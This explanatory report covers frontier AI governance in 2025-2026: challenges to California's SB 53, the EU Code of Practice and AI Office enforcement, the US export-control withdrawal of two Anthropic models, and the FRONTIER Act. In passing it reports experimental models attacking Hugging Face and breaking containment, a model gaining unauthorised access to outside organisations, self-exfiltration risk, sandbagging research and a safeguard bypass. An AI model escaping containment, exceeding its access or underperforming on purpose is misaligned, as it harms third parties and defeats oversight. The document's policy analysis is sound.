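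SB 53 became "a top target in Washington" as soon as Newsom signed it, according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that he considered burdensome. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and the Commerce Department to list those it found most burdensome. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws.

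An executive order can't repeal a state law. Only Congress, and agencies acting under powers Congress has given them, can preempt state law, which means displacing it with federal law. The Justice Department would have to persuade a court that a state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. It could argue that SB 53 burdens trade between states, but in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to California's rules on pork. A free speech challenge may be stronger, because SB 53 forces companies to publish their views on risk. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of another California law that made social media companies explain how they moderate content. A court might still treat test results and safety procedures as ordinary business disclosures, which get less free speech protection.

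The threat to withhold broadband grants may influence states more than the lawsuits do. A state that depends on the grants could decide not to pass a law, and then no court would rule on whether the threat was legal. California, New York and Illinois are large and rich enough to risk losing them.

In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress preempt state AI laws, which the order could not do. As Gallagher points out, the recommendations included no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks to replace those laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. It also lets California accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict. In November 2026 SB 53 was still in force, and Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law that could replace it.

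## The European Code of Practice

Congress can override California's law but not the European Union's AI Act, which applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many tasks. The Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties for developers of these models began a year later. The European Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026.

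### From a general duty to a detailed one

The Act's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, which it identifies mainly by a compute threshold. Article 55 requires their developers to evaluate each model using state-of-the-art methods, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. These duties are so general that one company could spend months on its assessment and another an afternoon, and both could claim to have complied.

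The Code of Practice, which the Commission released on 10 July 2025, sets out the duties in detail. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regards the Code's safety and security chapter as the clearest statement up to then of what the EU expects from frontier developers.

Signing the Code is voluntary. A company that signs can use the Code to show that it meets Article 55, while a company that refuses has the same duties and must show compliance in some other way. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) notes that the Commission has promised to trust signatories more, and to send non-signatories more requests for information and expect more detailed answers from them. Under the Act, the Commission must also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. But signing gives no immunity, and *Code of Practice for General-Purpose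 AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

The AI Office can fine a company only for breaking the Act, not the Code. However, a signatory that departs from the Code is no longer following the law in the way it said it would, which gives the Office much of its case that the company broke the Act.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went far beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories. So far Meta seems to have faced few consequences for refusing beyond the prospect of closer scrutiny.

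### Researchers as drafters

The Commission appointed nine independent experts to lead the drafting of the safety chapter, which took nine months, according to the chairs' statement in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Safety researchers rarely get to write rules themselves, but the nine included Yoshua Bengio, who also led the International AI Safety Report; Markus Anderljung of GovAI; and Marta Ziosi, who later co-authored the Carnegie report on California's law.

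Companies, civil society groups and other experts commented on each draft, and AI developers had their own workshops. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) attached key performance indicators to its measures, which would have given the AI Office something specific to check. The Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published that March, dropped them. The number of commitments on systemic risk fell from 16 in the third draft to 10 in the final text.

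The drafters merged some commitments, so they gave up less than the drop in the number of commitments suggests. But some protections got weaker. For example, the third draft had a separate commitment not to retaliate against employees who report risks, while the final text lists non-retaliation only as one example of what a "healthy risk culture" might look like. The drafts don't show which changes the companies obtained and which the drafters made to shorten the text.

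Many of the Code's ideas originally came from the companies. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) compared the third draft, measure by measure, with what leading developers had already promised or done. The Code's central document is a safety framework, so in Europe voluntary policies did become a floor for regulation, as hoped.

### What a signatory has to do

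A signatory first identifies the risks. It must always consider weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other risks and describe scenarios in which each risk could lead to harm.

It then analyses each risk by testing the model, working out how harm could occur, and estimating how likely and how severe it would be. Samwald and colleagues specify that testers need access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and that at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most risks.

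Next, the company decides whether the risks are acceptable. For each of the four main risks, it must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must also leave a safety margin for mistakes in its tests. It may develop, release or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. If it doesn't, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and where necessary hold back, restrict or recall the model.

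The Code contains an if-then commitment with no exception for the behaviour of rivals. Anthropic removed its own general promise to pause in February 2026, but it had already accepted a similar one in Europe by signing the Code. The weak point is that each company writes and applies its own criteria for acceptable risk. A company could presumably write criteria that take into account the danger from its competitors, and the AI Office would then have to argue that those criteria were inadequate.

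The safeguards must work against people trying to break them. The company's security must at least withstand an attack by about ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend. It must also withstand insiders, including an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the company. The security rules exempt any model less capable than one that anybody can download, because a thief would gain nothing by stealing it.

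The company must also have independent outsiders test the model, unless the model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process, or the company searched early enough and could not find anyone qualified. The evaluators must have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company. Read strictly, this could exclude a small firm that gets a large share of its income from one developer, as some auditors hired under the White House pledge might. After release, the company must give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

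Finally, the company reports serious incidents. It has two days to file a first report after learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI might not have had to report under California's law, fits the five-day category if the Code covers experimental models.

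The AI Office receives the company's framework unredacted within five business days of its approval. By the time a model goes on sale, the office should also have a full report on that model, redacted only where national security law requires it. A company acting in good faith can send an interim version first and the rest up to 15 business days later. California's emergency office cannot demand either document in full.

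### One requirement, from research to evidence

A test can easily underestimate a model. The testers may give it no tools, it may refuse the dangerous questions, or it may do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good examples often recovered the ability without the password. Evaluators use such training, along with better tools and instructions, to find out what a model can do, a process they call elicitation.

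The Code requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art techniques to elicit a model's abilities and minimise the risk of sandbagging. They must also apply at least as much skill as the people likely to misuse the model.

To find a breach, the AI Office would probably start with the company's report on the model, which must describe how the company elicited the model's abilities and include at least five random samples from each relevant test. If broken software spoiled a tenth of the attempts in a biology test, five samples would have a 41% chance of including at least one spoiled attempt, and 50 samples would have a 99.5% chance. The Office can and should ask for more samples.

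The Office could then test the model itself. If the model scored 60% when the Office's experts tested it, and the company had reported 20% (both invented figures), the company would need to explain the difference. It could answer that the Office used a technique nobody knew when the model came out. If true, that would be a good defence, because the company only had to use the best methods available at the time.

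### Duties that tighten as research advances

The Code defines "state of the art" as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". It defines best practice as the methods developers accept as best for assessing and reducing risk. So a company that skips a better method can't defend itself by showing that its competitors skip it too. When researchers develop a better test, signatories may have to adopt it even if no legislature has voted on it.

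This could eventually extend to the finding about models' written reasoning. The Code doesn't forbid developers from letting graders see that reasoning, but it mentions removing training data that might make a model's reasoning unfaithful, and it lists less readable reasoning among the changes a company might need to report to the AI Office. If a developer's safety case relied on reading a model's reasoning, and its graders had seen that reasoning in training, the Office could argue that the developer's methods were no longer state of the art.

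Unlike California's law, the Code also limits how far a company can weaken its framework. Signatories must keep their frameworks at least state-of-the-art through every update, and record each change and the reason for it. The Code also defines "appropriate", a word that lets companies escape many of their voluntary promises, as suitable and necessary for reducing systemic risk.

The drawback is that developers cannot be sure which methods count as state of the art. Nobody keeps an official list, and the companies that know most about these methods keep some of them secret. A developer could fairly complain that it learned the standard only when the Office accused it of falling short. European data protection law has used the phrase "state of the art" for computer security since 2018, so regulators are familiar with the idea, but computer security is a much more mature field. The Code reduces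 the problem by accepting other methods that give equal or better results.

The Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, could help settle what counts. Its chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, has long worked on catastrophic risks from AI. The panel can also start an investigation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, if a simple majority of members vote to alert the Commission to a systemic risk, the Commission can request information, evaluate the model and demand changes. This gives safety researchers a formal route from a finding to an enforcement action, which they lack in California.

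### Powers and fines

The AI Office has three main powers. It can demand documents and information. It can evaluate a model, itself or through outside experts, and require access to the model and its source code. It can also require a company to obey the law, reduce a risk or, in the extreme case, restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If a company offers its own remedy during an investigation, the Commission can make that offer legally binding, so that the company couldn't cancel it alone.

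The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for withholding information or access, but Article 101 of the Act applies the 3% maximum to those failures too.

For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, 3% is $300 million, or 300 times the maximum for a single violation in California. If the chance of detection is one in five, the expected fine in Europe is up to $60 million, which should deter such a company from skipping two weeks of tests to gain $3.8 million, as in the earlier example. But only a company with a turnover above $83 billion could face the $2.5 billion fine needed to deter the early release in the other example, where a model came out a month early. Alphabet could, since its maximum would be over €9 billion. Anthropic's maximum in 2026 would have been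 about $138 million, because the calculation uses its 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion. For a young company that is growing fast, the threat of having a model taken off the European market is probably a much stronger deterrent than the fine.

### What the AI Office has done so far

The powers took effect on schedule. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a law that would delay the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI from August 2026 to as late as December 2027 but would not change the date for general-purpose models. Models on sale before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

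Before August 2026, the Office could only hold what it called "technical compliance dialogues" with developers (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). As enforcement began, it opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Detailed rules on how it evaluates models and conducts cases that may end in a fine took effect on 10 August (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*).

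The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, did not name the recipients. She said some developers got no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

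On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told AI developers to "get their house in order". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the Office found these insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The European Commission confirmed the requests on 25 November in *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Office had asked both companies about every case in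 which a model broke containment, whether it affected the EU, and what they had changed as a result. The Scientific Panel contributed some of the questions.

By early December the Commission had not announced a fine, a compulsory evaluation or a restriction on any model under these rules.

### Does the Act cover experiments?

Some lawyers think OpenAI and Anthropic may not have broken the Act, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). They argue that the Act's research exemption covers testing. The exemption applies to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the models that attacked Hugging Face were experimental.

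Signatories to the Code agree to manage risk throughout a model's life, including during development. This helps the Commission only a little, because a voluntary code can't extend the law it explains.

The Commission has a better argument. A developer that sells a model must keep its risk assessment up to date, and under the Code a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model is a reason to revise it. Even if the escape itself broke no European law, a company that sold its next model without taking the escape into account might well break Article 55. The Office's question about what the companies have changed fits this argument. But the argument doesn't cover a model that a company uses only in its own laboratories, and that model may be its most dangerous.

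### Is the Office too slow, too small or too timid?

Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission gained its powers under that law in August 2023 and opened a case against X within months, but it didn't impose its first fine, €120 million against X, until December 2025. If an AI case took two years, the model would be obsolete before the case ended. The Office can demand safeguards or restrict a model without waiting to impose a fine, so it could act sooner, but it hasn't yet shown that it will.

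The AI Office is also short of staff. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that it had more than 140 staff in June 2026, with over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of the 40 have technical backgrounds. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission began adding a new team in July, and the Office can also call on the Scientific Panel and outside experts. Forty specialists can probably catch a missing report or a badly run test, but they would struggle to evaluate several frontier models at once.

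Political pressure from Washington could matter more than staffing. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies, and Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) predicted that the new powers would add to existing tension with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The threat did not stop the Commission from fining big technology companies billions of euros under other laws in July 2026, or from questioning two leading American developers that autumn. But ordering a popular American model off the market would test the Commission's resolve much more than questioning developers did.

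Developers can also avoid the rules by keeping products out of Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld an advanced version of its Llama model from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. Most companies have more to lose by leaving such a large market, and the leading American developers continued to sell there after the duties began. A boycott would still weaken the Office, which would have little legal power to inspect a model that isn't sold in Europe, even though that model could attack a European company just as easily as one that is. The Office would have to rely on the developer's goodwill, as it did before August 2026. Blockport's *EU in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over model access* reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access to its newest model during that earlier period and Anthropic did not.

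## The forced withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government used export controls, rather than an AI law, to force Anthropic to withdraw two frontier models it had released three days earlier. The EU's AI Office had not yet forced any company to withdraw a frontier model.

### A voluntary order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company did not release it to the public. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, an administration that disliked AI regulation changed course because of Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. Both models could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own. The White House drafted an executive order under which developers could show the government their most capable models before release.

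President Trump was due to sign it on 21 May. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that he called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, had phoned him that morning, reportedly to warn that a voluntary review could become a licensing system and help China catch up. The draft reportedly asked for access up to 90 days before release, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026).

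Trump signed a milder version on 2 June. According to Roll Call (2026), developers could submit a model up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", which would use their early access to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Joining was voluntary, and the order stated that it did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

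### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners working on cyber defence. Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards and went on general sale. The American and British governments had reviewed Fable before its release, according to the think tank CEPA.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter barred the company from giving foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the national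 security concern.

According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks said publicly that the government acted because a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work, and Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The partner was Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Amazon's report is more credible because the company stood to lose money if Anthropic got into trouble.

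Anthropic thought the finding was minor. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Weaker models found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic also warned that no developer could release a new model if one narrow bypass were enough for a recall, because nobody seems to know how to build safeguards that can't be bypassed.

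Anthropic's tests suggest that this bypass gave attackers very little, but they don't prove that another would be harmless. Fable shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic says can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model. Only the safeguards kept those abilities from the public. An official who learned of one bypass could reasonably want time to look for others, though this hardly explains the lack of written reasons.

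### Was access to a model an export?

Export controls usually stop companies from sending weapons, advanced chips or technical secrets abroad. They also cover the "deemed export", in which a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. The Commerce Department can impose a control quickly by sending a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that the company needs a licence for a certain export. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict semiconductor sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of the letter to Anthropic unprecedented.

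Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Its legal basis looked strained. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that one of the rules the letter cited, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, concerns military intelligence users in a few countries such as Russia and China. The order, however, covered foreigners from every country and named no military intelligence use. The letter also cited 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

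Even if that provision covers Fable, it would apply only if Anthropic were exporting the model. Users receive answers to their requests but never the model's weights, and the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls. The government could reply that a foreign rival can train its own model on the answers it collects, so access gradually transfers the technology. Harvard Law Review disputes this argument, noting that programmers can reconstruct source code from a finished program, with difficulty, yet the rules don't treat sharing the program as a deemed export.

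Rozenshtein finds the government's legal theory at least plausible, because a model's answer that helps someone build a controlled hacking tool might itself count as controlled technology. But in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members doubted existing law covered it. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June. The government withdrew the order a week later, and no court appears to have decided whether it was lawful.

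### What Anthropic did to get its models back

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model answers instead. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests than before during ordinary coding and debugging, which inconveniences Anthropic's customers. Anthropic reports that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did judge the old safeguards that strong, the case for the recall was weaker than Sacks suggested.

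Anthropic also made four promises:

- to give government testers earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with staff to help them;
- to tell the government quickly about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse;
- to provide teams and computing power for joint research;
- to work towards a shared voluntary standard for the industry.

Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of bypasses. One criterion is how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do. If Anthropic's tests were right, the bypass Amazon found would have scored very low on that criterion.

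On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, cited his department's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, but that phrase would not help another developer avoid the same order.

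### OpenAI waits for permission

OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 without needing a letter. On 26 June it gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and explained that the government had asked for this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news". In early July the administration reportedly approved a general release, which followed on 9 July (Forlini, 2026).

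Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, calls this a "de facto AI model licensing system". He had made the argument in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, for the Center for American Progress. He argues that no single step created a licence, but that together the steps let the president's officials decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. After June, every developer knew what might happen if it refused a request.

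Conner's description seems right. The administration could fairly reply that OpenAI would have broken no law by releasing GPT-5.6 to everyone, but the Commerce Department could have sent OpenAI a letter the same evening. The informality also protects the government, because a company that agrees to a request has no order to challenge in court. Just Security notes that a compulsory licence would need a statute and that courts would quickly block one without it.

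### Sixty secret pages

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline and decided not to publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), while companies outside the talks did not know what was in it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) later reported some of the contents. During the 30-day review, the framework would limit which employees could use a model, keep the model in a high-security environment and require detailed logs of who used it. These precautions sound good and are more specific than anything in California's SB 53.

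Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. The government handed over 132 pages within two weeks, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found that the pages revealed very little. After the two sides agreed on a narrower request, the government still refused to release key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in early November.

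Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the refusal letter of 30 October. The government withheld 30 records, 60 pages in all, on grounds that included national security and commercial confidentiality. One record is the seven-page framework itself, and 28 are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared to use a model before its release. The earliest message is dated 25 June, so officials were clearing partners five weeks before the framework was ready.

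Some secrecy is justified, because a published test of hacking ability could help attackers, and developers could train their models to pass it. But the government could still reveal how it chooses trusted partners, how long a review may last and how a company can appeal, since none of this would help attackers. The 30-day limit in the June order applies only to the voluntary review, and the letter to Anthropic set no date by which the government had to reconsider. Appeals are also hard, because the export control statute exempts the department's decisions from most of the usual rules for court review of federal agencies. A company can still argue that an order went beyond the statute or violated the Constitution, but that could take months.

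### The licensing that researchers proposed in 2023

Safety researchers had asked for something quite different. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues from universities, think tanks and AI companies, proposed that government, industry and outside experts develop safety standards and keep them up to date. Developers would register with a regulator and report to it, so that it could see what they were building. The regulator would have legal powers to enforce the standards, possibly by licensing the release of frontier models.

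Under the suggested standards, a developer would test a model for dangerous capabilities before release, have outside experts examine it, and follow a set procedure that ties the scope of the release to the risk. After release, the developer would keep watching for new evidence and respond to it.

Amazon's report was new evidence of this kind. Under the 2023 proposal, a regulator might still have suspended Fable, but it would have judged the model against standards that Anthropic knew before the launch. In reality, Anthropic had let two governments review the model but still had to withdraw it three days after release. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result "the worst version" of licensing, because it was arbitrary and came after customers had begun to rely on the model.

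The 2023 proposal would also have run into trouble because it depended on good standards, and three years later the industry still had no agreed way to measure how serious a bypass was. A regulator waiting for perfect standards would have approved either everything or nothing.

### The Pentagon and the "supply-chain risk"

Many people suspected that the government had singled out Anthropic out of dislike for the company. Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department had declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after contract talks broke down, as Fortune (2026) reports. Anthropic had wanted extra limits on how the armed forces could use its models. The label normally applies to companies with ties to foreign adversaries, and it pressures military contractors to stop using a company's products.

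The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes. It had a serious argument because a private supplier arguably should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out, and a commander can't depend on software that its maker might restrict. Anthropic's caution also had a technical basis. The Federation of American Scientists describes frontier systems as "probabilistic and brittle" and says that their developers lack mature methods of testing them for high-stakes national security work. The Pentagon could have protected itself by buying from another supplier. Its label went further by threatening Anthropic's business with other companies. Rozenshtein calls the label "legally dubious", and Anthropic was still fighting it in court in August.

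Some evidence suggests that the Commerce Department acted in June to punish Anthropic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the action, writing that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon right to have expelled the company, and the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable hacking abilities. Other evidence points away from punishment. The warning came from one of Anthropic's investors, the government dropped the controls within three weeks, and it soon asked OpenAI to hold back a model too. Even the Center for American Progress, a harsh critic of the administration, concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

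An outsider can't tell which explanation is right, and this is a problem even if the officials acted in good faith. If the government had published its criteria, anyone could have checked whether Fable failed them and whether GPT-5.5 passed.

### From a few executives to a few officials

The Commerce Department's order shows that a government can stop a frontier model within hours. No company promise or state fine had achieved anything comparable. But the order worked only because Anthropic ran the models on its own servers, and a government cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. The order also left Anthropic free to train new models and to let its American staff use the two it had withdrawn. Control over releases would not have stopped OpenAI's experimental models from attacking Hugging Face a month later.

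The order was binding, but Anthropic could not have complied in advance because the government had never stated the rule. Safety researchers who had worried about relying on the good sense of a few chief executives now had to rely on that of a few officials instead. Those officials took a product away from hundreds of millions of people, a month after a single phone call had been enough to stop the president from signing a voluntary review.

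Conner imagines how a president could abuse this power. The government could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or hold back one company's model while approving a model from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. It could also demand changes to what a model says about politics as a condition of release. He offers no evidence that any of this has happened, but under a secret system the public might never find out if it did.

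Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, also points out that the government has no trusted process for evaluating models and no proportionate remedies when it finds a problem. Such remedies could have included giving Anthropic a week to block the technique or restricting only Fable's work on cybersecurity.

Anthropic itself wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases. *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties two days before the letter arrived. He also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

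Congress could let an official suspend a model immediately, but have the suspension lapse after, say, 14 days unless the official publishes reasons and a judge upholds them. With a 14-day limit, the June order would have ended on 26 June or gone before a judge. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make prior approval a legal requirement, but a new licensing law would not by itself stop a president from using export controls again. Conner therefore wants disclosure and judicial review to apply to any restriction on an AI model, whichever law the government uses.

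## The federal bills of 2026

By early December 2026, Congress had neither given the June order a clear legal basis nor forbidden it. But its members had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ most on who decides whether a model is safe enough.

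### From a moratorium to a safety bill

In 2025 the best-known AI proposal in Congress was a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove it from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It combined rules much like those of California's SB 53 with licensed auditors, whistleblower protections and a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal safety framework yet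 proposed, but thought it harmful on balance because it would preempt state laws.

On 23 July, while the attack on Hugging Face was in the news, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the safety part as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (2026), cosponsor Suhas Subramanyam called it "not perfect" but a step in the right direction. By August, Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing models and was pressing for a September committee vote (Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026)).

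### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The July text, published as the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), puts developers in three tiers.

- Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model it releases and report safety incidents to the Commerce Department.
- A "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. It must also publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it does.
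- A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period, must also hire an independent verification organisation that the department has licensed. About five companies would probably qualify.

A company has to pass both the revenue test and the spending test to enter a higher tier. A laboratory that spends $20 billion but sells nothing would stay in the lowest tier, and if it also released nothing, it would not have to produce any model reports.

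The bill fixes the worst gap in SB 53 by counting loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. The developer has 72 hours to report it. Under the bill, OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the attack on Hugging Face.

The bill also gives researchers a possible way to get a finding into every framework. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for the frameworks and review them every year. The Under Secretary could try to require every framework to include a check that graders never see a model's written reasoning. Companies might object that the bill only lets the official list the subjects a framework must cover. SB 53 doesn't give any California official the power to add required subjects.

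Breaking the reporting, framework or verification rules could cost up to $1 million a day. The company in the SB 53 example gained $3.8 million by skipping two weeks of tests and had a one in five chance of getting caught. Its violation would have to continue for 20 days before the expected fine exceeded the gain. This would deter violations better than California's penalty, though a company could still run the skipped tests in the third week and come out ahead.

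### A safety standard without a clear duty to meet it

An ordinary audit under the bill checks whether a company follows its framework. A licensed verification organisation must also assess whether the framework is adequate. It reports to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months. It loses its licence if models it has approved prove inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the company ignored its advice. This makes a lenient report much riskier for the organisation than for an auditor hired under the White House pledge, although the company still chooses its verifier.

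The company must respond to each report within 14 days by describing what it has done or will do about the recommended corrections. The verifier then gives an opinion on whether that is enough. But the bill doesn't clearly oblige the company to make the corrections. It fines companies for refusing access or failing to reply, but doesn't expressly forbid releasing a model that the verifier has judged inadequate. The Under Secretary must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action". These rules might fill this gap, or they might apply only to the verifiers.

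The standard is also weak, because it treats protection as acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. To use invented figures, suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that kills 100,000 people, and a verifier values each life at $10 million. The expected loss is $10 billion, so a model expected to bring $11 billion in benefits would pass. Few people would let a company build a chemical plant near a city on those terms. The verifier would also have to get many of its benefit estimates from the company that hopes to sell the model.

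### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", whether the company is developing it, releasing it or using it internally. This would work as follows:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer must first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time, in which case the Secretary must explain why in writing.
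2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of that request and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue it, the Secretary must issue a final order with written reasons, and normally publish it.
4. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding. The developer can challenge it in a federal court in Washington.

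A company that defied an order could face fines of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

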